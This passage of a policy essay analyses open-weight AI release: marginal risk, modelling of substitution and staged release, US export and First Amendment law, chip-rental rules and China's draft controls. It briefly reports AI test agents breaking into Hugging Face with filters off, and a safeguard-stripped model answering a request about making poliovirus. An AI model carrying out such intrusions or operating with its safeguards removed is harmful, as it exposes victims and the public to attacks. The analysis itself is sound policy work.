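Although Beam outscored human experts on a test about dangerous pathogens, Reflection AI could still call Beam's added risk immaterial because other open-weight models scored almost as well. The next developer can then include Beam among the models it compares its own with. Wallace and colleagues warned of this when they tested gpt-oss. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" and says decisions to release open weights must not depend on such comparisons.

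If each new release raises total risk by 5 percent, 15 releases will slightly more than double it, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

Test scores are poor evidence of this growth. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the best models were within five points of human experts on a test of practical biology, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss was 1.2 points behind the company's best closed model. By November 2026, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison were far above the experts on the pathogen test. But gpt-oss was one of the 13, so much of the apparent rise comes from the change of test.

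The objection is sound, but marginal risk is still useful. It is the right measure of what blocking one release would achieve, because people can use the other models instead. A government considering a rule for all developers should look at the total risk, since ten similar releases may each have a marginal risk near zero even though stopping all ten would prevent a great deal of harm.

Eight of the 12 models that Reflection AI used for comparison come from Chinese developers, so a rule that bound only American companies would have left most of the alternatives available. A fixed limit on how dangerous a published model may be can keep risk from rising gradually with each release only if most developers near the frontier respect it.

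### Who finds a substitute first

Marginal risk also differs between groups of users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, distill a hosted model or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic misusers take whatever is easy to get. Defenders range from large security firms to volunteers who maintain free software.

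Suppose a developer keeps a new model on its own servers. Members of each group then find an adequate substitute at some random time. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one stays constant for anyone still looking, at a rate λ per year, which makes the average wait 1/λ years. The share of a group that has found a substitute by time t is then:

1 − e^(−λt)

The rest of the group, a share of e^(−λt), still has nothing. If the developer publishes the weights instead, everybody has the model at once. Let q be how much useful capability the model gives a member of the group. Publication adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute anyway, so on average it adds:

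capability added by time t = q × e^(−λt)

In the formula for harm averted, s is the share of the stopped harm that comes back through substitutes. Each group has its own s, which grows over time, so a regulator who uses a single value for everyone could badly misjudge a restriction.

The table gives the formula's results for one year after the release decision. Commey works out the first and last cases, and the middle case uses the paper's standard values.

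| Case | Adversaries' λ | Defenders' λ | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find substitutes faster (q = 1 for both) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Commey's standard values (q = 1.10 and 0.95) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Adversaries gain five times as much from the model (q = 5 and 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

In the top row, adversaries would wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders eight months. Publication then adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders, which is a strong reason to keep the model hosted. With the standard values, adversaries find substitutes a little faster than defenders, and publication helps defenders slightly more. In the bottom row, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publication still helps adversaries more because the model is so useful to them.

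Opportunistic misusers hardly look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and publication adds nearly the full q for them, no matter how much time passes. A restriction can therefore hold back many less determined people, which weakens the common argument that restricting a model is pointless because determined attackers will get one anyway. That argument may still be right about states.

At the other extreme, restricting one more model changes nothing for a state that already has an equivalent, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that the restriction is worthwhile in that case only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

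The standard version of the model unrealistically assumes that people can use even the largest published weights immediately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3 as a service, far more than are needed just to hold the compressed weights. Tse and colleagues argue that the misuse risk from the biggest open-weight models is therefore concentrated among attackers with ample resources. Those attackers also have the most other ways to get a capable model, so open release may add less risk than the model's test scores suggest. The hardware requirements also keep small defenders from using the largest models, unless they rent the hardware.

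### A head start for selected defenders

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish their protective work before adversaries find a substitute. Let μ be the rate at which they finish. If the developer waits as long as necessary before publishing, the chance that the defenders finish first is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ)

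If the developer publishes after a fixed period of τ years, the chance is lower, because the defenders must also finish before publication:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If adversaries wait five months on average, which is within the range of recent measurements for cyber capability, λ is 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 a year. Commey's standard value for μ is 2.5, so the defenders need 4.8 months on average. The chance that they finish first is at most 2.5 ÷ (2.4 + 2.5), or about 0.51. That chance is 0.17 with a one-month head start, 0.36 with three months, and almost 0.51 with a year, so waiting longer than a year would add almost nothing.

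This is an illustration, not a forecast, and nobody has measured μ. It treats the lag between releases as the average time an adversary needs to find a substitute, although theft or distillation could be quicker and a criminal might need months to make use of a new model. It also assumes that adversaries and defenders progress independently, and that one typical defender can represent them all.

The result also depends on the constant rate, under which some adversaries find a substitute in the first week. If the substitute instead arrived after exactly five months, the defenders' chance of finishing first would rise from 0.51 to 0.65.

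Speeding up the defenders helps more than lengthening an already long head start. If they worked twice as fast, the upper limit in the example would rise to 0.68. In Commey's case of slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), a full year's head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time. A government that arranges early access should therefore ask how soon the recipients will install their fixes and how much of the economy those recipients protect.

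### Which release policy comes out best

Commey compares whole policies by adding up the benefits of access, the harm from each group, and a one-time penalty for open weights because nobody can recall them. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as how common casual misuse is and how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations in which it is best |
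|---|---|---|
| Publish with default safeguards | Moderate casual misuse, and many defenders who put the model to work | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then publish | More misuse, but wide access still helps defence | 31.3% |
| Keep the model hosted or restricted | Severe misuse, and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse to prevent | 6.8% |

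These percentages count how often a policy wins among the input combinations Commey chose. They are not probabilities, and they change a great deal with that choice. With narrower input ranges, keeping the model restricted wins only 7.7 percent of the time. With wider ranges it wins 32.3 percent, almost the same as publishing with safeguards at 33.4 percent. The 43.6 percent figure therefore reflects Commey's assumptions and is not evidence for open release.

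Restriction comes out ahead in 2.5 percent of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2 percent in the highest quarter. Its share is 25.3 percent where adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9 percent where they are fastest. The assumed benefits of openness matter more than the speed of substitution, since restriction's share falls from 31.5 percent where those benefits are smallest to 6.5 percent where they are largest. Much of the argument over open weights may therefore be about how valuable they are, not how quickly attackers find alternatives.

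With the standard values in Commey's paper, giving selected defenders a head start is slightly better than publishing with safeguards. The best head start is 1.72 years, but the paper considers only head starts of up to two years, and Commey warns against treating the figure as a recommendation. If people need time before they can use published weights, immediate publication is better only when defenders can use them sooner than sophisticated adversaries can.

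All of the inputs to the paper's model are assumptions. The paper lists what someone would have to measure, including how long each kind of attacker and defender takes to find a substitute, how many attackers could act only after a public release, and how often providers' filters block legitimate security work. AISI's figures on lags and prices are the closest evidence, but they describe AI model releases and list prices, not how quickly anyone attacks or defends. A regulator could use the paper's model to decide what to measure, but not yet to choose a policy.

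Developers' own choices don't settle the question either. Commey notes that a company that sells access to its model profits from keeping it hosted, whether or not this improves security. A company that publishes weights may gain users and weaken competitors while the harm from misuse falls on others. Either company may sincerely believe that its business model is also the safest policy.

### Defenders who needed their own copy

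The clearest recent case of defenders relying on an open-weight model is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading hosted models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

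Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines for the analysis, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. According to SC Media, it advised other defenders to have a model they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident".

The attackers had worked with the usual cyber filters switched off, while the same kind of filter hindered the victim. This is a real drawback of safeguards on hosted models. Open weights gave the victim a way around it, which a ban would remove. But one case can't show how common the problem is. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, and nobody has compared how well hosted and open-weight models do the same investigation. The company also runs the main platform for sharing open-weight models, so it had the skills to set one up quickly and a commercial reason to tell the story.

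Developers could give defenders access without publishing weights. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified emergency teams a mode with fewer filters, in an isolated workspace with full records. A developer could also give critical companies a private copy of the model. Either arrangement would suit a large bank or a power company. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software probably wouldn't qualify for either, and attackers often look for such poorly defended targets.

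According to Commey, Hugging Face still recommends safeguards on hosted models, with a self-hosted model as a fallback. The fallback doesn't have to be the newest model, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and still good enough for reading logs. A rule that delayed only the most dangerous new models would leave such tools available, but defenders would be at a disadvantage whenever an attacker had a better model.

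### Poorer defenders and countries

Restrictions also affect countries differently. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips AI needs. The United States and China had 49 cloud regions with such chips, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers, and adapt it to local languages and laws.

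Gomes argues that without open weights, a government must either send its citizens' data to a foreign provider or forgo AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits, and gives the example of models fine-tuned for minority languages that large companies neglect.

The evidence is weaker for Gomes's claim that restriction pushes people into unsupervised channels. A smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade hardware controls. In a survey, 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used AI tools against the rules. Neither example shows what people do when a government restricts open weights. The resale of Claude in China is better evidence, but it concerns a hosted model.

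Defenders of restriction can reply that poorer countries also have the most to lose from misuse. A hospital with old software and no security staff is an easy target for a criminal with a downloaded model, and a country with few laboratories would struggle in an epidemic. These countries may need protection from a dangerous model at least as much as access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, but it doesn't make this claim for every model.

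How much a restriction harms these countries depends mainly on which models it covers. A limit on all open weights would take away the small models that clinics, schools and local governments can run. A delay for a few of the largest models would harm them much less, since hardly any of them could run a model like Kimi K3 themselves. The delay would still do some harm, because local companies can rent the hardware to run large models and developers often make small models by distilling large ones. Subsidised access to hosted models could make up part of the loss, but a government would reasonably want a guarantee against another sudden shutdown like Anthropic's in June 2026.

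## What US law can reach, at home and abroad

Delaying the largest open-weight models would require a legal basis. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026, but export law stops applying to most information once it is public. Congress could pass a new law, but it would have to comply with the First Amendment, and foreign developers would have little reason to obey it.

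### Why export law stops at publication

The export regulations exclude unclassified technology and software that somebody has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting a file on a website open to everyone is enough, and after that nobody needs an export licence to send it abroad, even to a country under an American arms embargo.

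Meta's initial release of its first Llama model would not qualify, because Meta shared it only with approved researchers. Kimi K3 almost certainly qualifies because Moonshot's licence lets anyone pass the weights on, although the separate agreement Moonshot requires from some companies could be grounds for dispute. The section doesn't specify who must publish the weights, so a thief who posted stolen weights might end the export controls on them, though the theft would still be a crime.

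The Commerce Department controls certain encryption software even after it is published, and does the same for design files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. It created these controls by regulation, so it could try to add one for dangerous model weights, which resemble the gun files because a computer can run them as they are. But the new control would be useful mainly before the weights are first uploaded.

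In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce created an export control specifically for model weights, called 4E091. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and left out open models. Companies would have needed a licence to send the covered weights to any country from 15 May 2025, with exceptions for low-risk cases, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). Mondaq reports that officials would generally have refused applications, and that they excluded open-weight models because of how they weighed the risks and benefits at the time. A company would therefore have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them to everybody, which Gomes calls the open-weight paradox.

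The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it on 19 November 2026. The repeal removed the category for weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight confirms in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and no category in the export rules now covers weights by name. Commerce can still send an individual company a letter about weights it keeps private.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The government's two obvious options under the regulations are to control weights while a company still keeps them private and to control the chips that developers need for their next model. Neither affects someone who already has a capable model and a machine to run it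 on.

### Whether weights are speech

A rule requiring permission to publish weights would raise a constitutional question, because the First Amendment protects publishing. It's unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

There are reasonable arguments for and against treating the publication of weights as speech. Developers publish weights partly to share research, and other researchers study them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on selling pharmacies' prescription records and said that creating and sharing information is speech. On the other hand, no person writes the numbers in a weights file or can read an idea in them, and most people download the file to run it, much as they would buy a machine.

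The nearest precedents are about encryption, which the government treated as a weapon in the early 1990s. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to a court.

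*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. The panel had also limited its decision to source code. It did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version a computer runs, and weights look more like object code than source code.

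In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges must also consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may regulate it. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Officials would let him export a printed book chapter containing the code but not the same text in electronic form. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, so it never decided whether the export licensing system was lawful.

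Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the encryption disputes established the government's power to control intangible code. That is correct but incomplete, because the courts also took the First Amendment seriously, and the government mostly stopped requiring permission to publish encryption code. Today a programmer who posts such code must, at most, notify officials. A similar requirement to notify officials before publishing weights would be much easier to defend in court than a licence requirement.

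If weights are not speech, a rule needs only a rational purpose. If they are speech, but the government is regulating what the model can do rather than any idea it expresses, courts usually require the rule to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York used this test to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

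A limit on models that help people make biological weapons would have a good chance of passing the same test. Few honest users need that help, so the rule would restrict little legitimate work. A limit on models that find software flaws would be harder to defend, because security staff use the same ability every day.

Foreign developers outside the United States can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. A platform or university could therefore challenge a ban on Chinese weights. The government would cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on TikTok, which upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. A model downloaded to a company's own machines sends nothing back to its developer, so the government would need another justification,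 such as the model's usefulness for attacks.

### What a constitutional licence would require

Requiring a licence to publish is harder to defend in court than punishing someone after publication. The requirement is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech before anyone has heard it, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unlawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

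A court has treated weapons information differently at least once. In 1979 a federal judge considered the danger grave enough to temporarily bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information and made the restraint pointless.

Vagle proposes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. This is sensible because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system years after developers had begun to rely on it, perhaps during an emergency.

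The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court set limits on a state board that censored films:

- The board may hold up a film only for a short, fixed period before a judge becomes involved.
- The board has to go to court and prove its case, so the filmmaker doesn't have to sue.
- The court has to decide quickly.

Under these rules, a developer might have to notify Commerce 30 days before publishing a model above some threshold and give an evaluator the weights. The developer could publish on day 31 unless Commerce had persuaded a judge that the model was too dangerous. The *Freedman* rules may not strictly apply to regulation of what a model does, since the Supreme Court has been more lenient with permit requirements unrelated to a speaker's message. Following them would still protect developers from an official who wanted to punish a critic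 or favour a friend.

Anthropic's draft meets the *Freedman* conditions fairly well because it leaves the decision to a judge. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders meet them less well because they can be issued without one. Courts could review those orders only on constitutional grounds, but a developer who wanted to publish weights would have such a ground.

A new exception in the export regulations would be the weakest choice. Commerce could write it fairly quickly, but an American developer would have a good case against it. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, which was one of the faults the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules. Congress would do better to pass a separate statute that sets a deadline for decisions and lets a judge review them.

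### Banning a dangerous open-weight model

A licence wouldn't help with a dangerous model that its developer has already published, perhaps in another country. MacCarthy argues that safety reviews would achieve little without a ban on models that fail them. In one of MacCarthy's examples, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't report whether the instructions were correct.

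Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that people around the world share published weights within minutes, so a US ban would stop American companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway.

MacCarthy replies that people made the same argument against gun control. Governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, although some people break those laws. Most people who want a large model get it from a platform such as Hugging Face and run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies have to obey US law. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies would not look for it.

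The gun comparison overstates how well a ban would work. Someone has to make and deliver each gun, but one remaining copy of a model can supply everyone who finds it. Illegal images and pirated films are closer comparisons. The law has made both less visible but hasn't eliminated either, and piracy is still common. Still, MacCarthy is right that a ban can be useful without stopping everybody. Its value depends on which users each measure would stop.

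| Measure | People it would probably stop | People who could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| American platforms must remove the weights | Casual misusers, and most businesses | Anyone who has a copy or finds a foreign site |
| American cloud companies must not offer the model | People who use it through a ready-made service | Customers who rent bare machines and load their own copy |
| Cloud companies must also check who rents large machines | Many individuals and small gangs without hardware | States, gangs with their own machines or false identities, and customers of foreign clouds |
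| Businesses must not use the model in the United States | Nearly all established companies | Criminals, and everyone abroad |
| Foreign developers must pass US tests to sell in the United States | Developers that want American customers | Developers that publish weights for nothing |

The cloud measures would be most effective against very large models. A ban on renting machines for Kimi K3 would keep some people from running it even though they could easily download the file. Enforcement would be imperfect because companies that rent out bare machines usually don't inspect what customers load, although companies that sell a model's answers know which model they are running. Checking the customer is more reliable than looking for banned files, since any change to a model produces a different file.

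The cloud measures would do almost nothing about a small model that runs on a laptop. Removing the weights from major platforms would still keep them from people who don't look past the first search result. Like trained refusals, removal would help against impulsive misuse but not a determined attacker.

A ban would also cost businesses more the longer the model had been in use. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded over a billion times and are the base of about 40 percent of new modified models on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If officials banned a widely used base model a year after its release, thousands of companies might have to replace products built on it. Officials would also have to decide whether the ban covered distant descendants of the model, many of which might be harmless. A ban in the first week would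 cost businesses much less, which is another reason for testers to see the weights before publication.

Another article, from Just Security, opposes export controls on open models because the controls would leak and disrupt innovation. It proposes assessing each model's risk and choosing how to release it accordingly. This is compatible with the position of MacCarthy, who also opposes a general ban on open weights and would ban only models that fail a safety assessment.

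Officials would probably need a new statute to ban a foreign model. Presidents often restrict foreign technology under an emergency economic powers law, but Congress barred them from using that law against informational materials such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this limit to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A court that considered model weights to be informational materials might block a ban on a foreign model for the same reason.

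### Market access as leverage

MacCarthy would require any AI model sold in the United States to comply with US safety rules, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic. The current federal review excludes open-weight models, and MacCarthy thinks this exclusion gives China less reason to negotiate.

The pressure this would put on a Chinese developer depends on what it wants from the American market. A developer that publishes its weights gives away much of what it could otherwise sell. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, says that Chinese companies have accepted lower revenue in return for worldwide adoption and a reputation. Losing access to American businesses would damage both. It would also cost Moonshot the fees that its licence lets it negotiate with American cloud companies.

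That might be enough to make a company test its model more carefully. It probably wouldn't be enough to stop a release that the Chinese government wanted, and it wouldn't affect a developer with no American customers. If the tests were unreasonable, Chinese developers could abandon the American market and keep publishing for everyone else. American companies would then lose access to the models while criminals kept them, which is Peng's objection.

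### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has more power over foreign developers through the chips they train on. The Commerce Department already required a licence to ship the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. On 19 November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, restricted these rentals with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

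Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know that it will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered, so a data centre that later starts serving Chinese companies needs a licence too. Because the rule controls hardware, Commerce doesn't have to decide whether remote use is an export.

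The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across all the Chinese companies that a data centre serves. The measure for a chip is:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. Holland & Knight explains that separate sites count together if their operators link them into a single pool.

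A laboratory could do a good deal with 760 H100s. Suppose that it trains with 16-bit numbers, at which each chip is half as fast, and gets 40 percent of the chips' top speed. In a year they would perform:

760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The largest Chinese training runs so far took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. Matching one would take about two years, or one year with 8-bit numbers. Either is too slow for a leading laboratory, so the threshold looks well chosen for restricting large training runs.

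A rule on rented chips would restrict distillation much less. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba held 2,000 tokens, they would come to about 300 billion tokens. Training on that text would take about 9 × 10²² operations for a model that uses 50 billion weights for each token, and the same 760 chips could do it in under four days. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, can need far more computation, but such a rule can't replace defences against distillation.

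Other parts of the rule make evasion harder. An exporter has to find out how a data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre won't explain, Commerce presumes that the exporter knew about the Chinese use. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company. Exporters need a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except to American companies that file reports. Holland & Knight's list also includes the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt from the data-centre rule, so Commerce relies on operators to report honestly how they use the chips.

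### Early signs of an effect

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and Commerce will consider each application separately, according to *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Any effects before the deadline are therefore partly a response to what companies expect.

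Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, quotes an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on better defences against distillation. The source thinks the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect in late November, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the original delay.

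Moonshot is more exposed because it rents most of its training capacity and prefers foreign suppliers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The company has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. The new rule also covers European data centres, so capacity there would help only if Moonshot stayed below the threshold or the operator got a licence.

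A longer wait between releases makes the average lag longer, even if each new model is just as close to the frontier at release. If every model is three months behind when it comes out and a new one comes out every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. If a new one comes out every twelve months, the lag grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine.

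Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* also suggests that tighter chip rules and distillation defences could widen the gap to nine months, from three to six in September, though nobody has measured this effect yet. The accounts of delay come mostly from unnamed people, and a company may prefer to blame a late model on American restrictions rather than on its own mistakes. But Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, so the rule has very probably begun to change where the chips go.

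Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that American defences against distillation slow the updates between major models, while American limits on rented computing slow the long training runs behind the major models themselves. A source told Reuters that Moonshot has already begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use. Anthropic accused Z.ai of the same kind of switching. Such switching strengthens the case for a common standard. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation.

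Chinese chips are the main uncertainty. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, compared with 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware. China would need about 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Rubin on that measure, and it struggles to make enough. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei for some time, so the rule should hurt them less than Moonshot and Alibaba. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei systems can work reliably throughout a long training run.

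Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading American ones at first, and Chinese developers to depend less on foreign chips later. If that happens, the rule will have delayed Chinese developers but weakened its own future effect on them. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general can delay a rival but no longer determine who leads. A delay is still valuable if defenders use it.

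The rule does not stop people from misusing models that are already public. Running Kimi K3 takes far fewer chips than the threshold, and the rule applies to Chinese AI companies, so it would not cover most criminals.

### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict the models its companies publish. In July 2026 commerce ministry officials were reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 items, including leading AI models, to its list of controlled technologies. Companies would need a licence to export a covered model's weights, source code or training methods.

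According to ChinaTalk's reading, the draft covers any model that meets at least one of three thresholds.

| Threshold in the draft | Kimi K3 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | No Chinese model is estimated to exceed about 2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| At least 2 trillion weights | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
| Among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use | Topped a major coding ranking at its release | Very probably |

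Kimi K3 would therefore be covered on size alone. If a model had to meet every threshold, no Chinese model released by 20 October would have been covered, because none had used enough computation.

The gap between size and computation arises because many Chinese laboratories save computing power by building models that use only a small part of their weights on each token. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model that used all 2 trillion weights on each token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. If it used only 50 billion of them, it would need more than 300 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. A threshold based on computation alone, such as the one in California's SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, can therefore miss very large Chinese models.

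A developer can avoid the size threshold by staying just below 2 trillion weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November with 750 billion weights and says it performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. The top-ten test might still cover such a model, but it is vague because the draft does not say which organisations' rankings count, and rankings often disagree.

The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not require Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3. It could affect the next generation of models. GLM-5.5 will have about 3 trillion weights, and Z.ai might need a licence to publish them if the rule is finalized first. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish sooner.

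From 16 October until the final list takes effect, exporters must register with the ministry before exporting anything on the draft list. This duty covers selling or licensing the technology abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. It isn't clear whether posting weights for free counts, but the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases.

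Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the temporary duty was in force. That model also has 2.8 trillion weights, far above the draft's size threshold. The draft did not stop the release, but Moonshot may have registered first, since the duty is to register and not to wait for a licence.

The public had a month to comment on the draft, until about mid-November. ChinaTalk analysed it in the first days of that period, and the ministry could still change the thresholds or the treatment of open weights in the final list. Chinese leaders also have reasons to be lenient. In July President Xi Jinping reaffirmed the country's commitment to open-source AI, Trivium reports, and open release has won Chinese companies users around the world.

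China's purpose also differs from that of an American safety rule. ChinaTalk describes the controls on leading models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The ministry might therefore block a harmless model with a valuable design and license a dangerous one with an ordinary design. But requiring laboratories to ask before publishing still gives the Chinese government time to consider the risks, and the US government does not have that time with its own open-weight developers.

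If China did restrict its best models, American rules would become more effective because fewer new substitutes would be available, and the strongest open-weight models might come from American companies, which Congress can regulate. Such a restriction could limit proliferation more than anything the US government can order, but the Chinese government could reverse it at any time.

### Agreements with China and other countries

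MacCarthy thinks international cooperation, above all with China, is the answer to the limits of US jurisdiction. In August, MacCarthy expected American and Chinese officials to begin talks on AI safety in September. The two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres despite disagreeing about trade. MacCarthy argues they could also cooperate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, provided the subject stays narrow and technical.

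Under a narrow agreement, both countries might bar their developers from publishing any model that fails an agreed test for biological weapons risk. Compliance would be unusually easy to monitor because, unlike training, the release of weights is public, and both governments could download and test them. Agreeing on the test would be harder, because officials would have to share some knowledge of what makes a model dangerous. A government could also cheat by leaking a model's weights and blaming thieves.

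Biological threats are a better starting point than hacking for an agreement between the United States and China. An epidemic could spread to both countries, whereas each government hacks the other and would hesitate to limit tools it values. The chip rule gives Washington something to offer, but it may also make Chinese officials suspect that an American safety proposal is another way to slow their industry.

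Two countries would not be enough for long, since companies elsewhere also publish weights. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a wider arrangement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

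The G20 includes most of the governments that matter, among them the United States, China and the European Union, but it works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions. Disclosure and independent checks would help most with rules on how developers test and run their models, which copying weakens least. They wouldn't delay a release unless governments also agreed on which models nobody should publish, and the announced list does not include such an agreement. The Compact could still help the group's poorer countries, which would hear about dangerous models sooner.

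Any agreement on publication would also need domestic law to support it. If China adopts its draft, it will have a licensing system it could use to hold back a dangerous model. The United States has no equivalent for its developers, so an American negotiator could ask China to restrict open-weight models but could not yet promise the same in return.

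## Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Even a working agreement with China would probably only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because developers elsewhere can reproduce it more cheaply every year. Some researchers therefore want governments to use the delay to prepare, for example by helping hospitals fix their software before criminals have the new tools. Others think a few capabilities are so dangerous that governments must keep them from terrorists permanently.

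### The case for adaptation buffers

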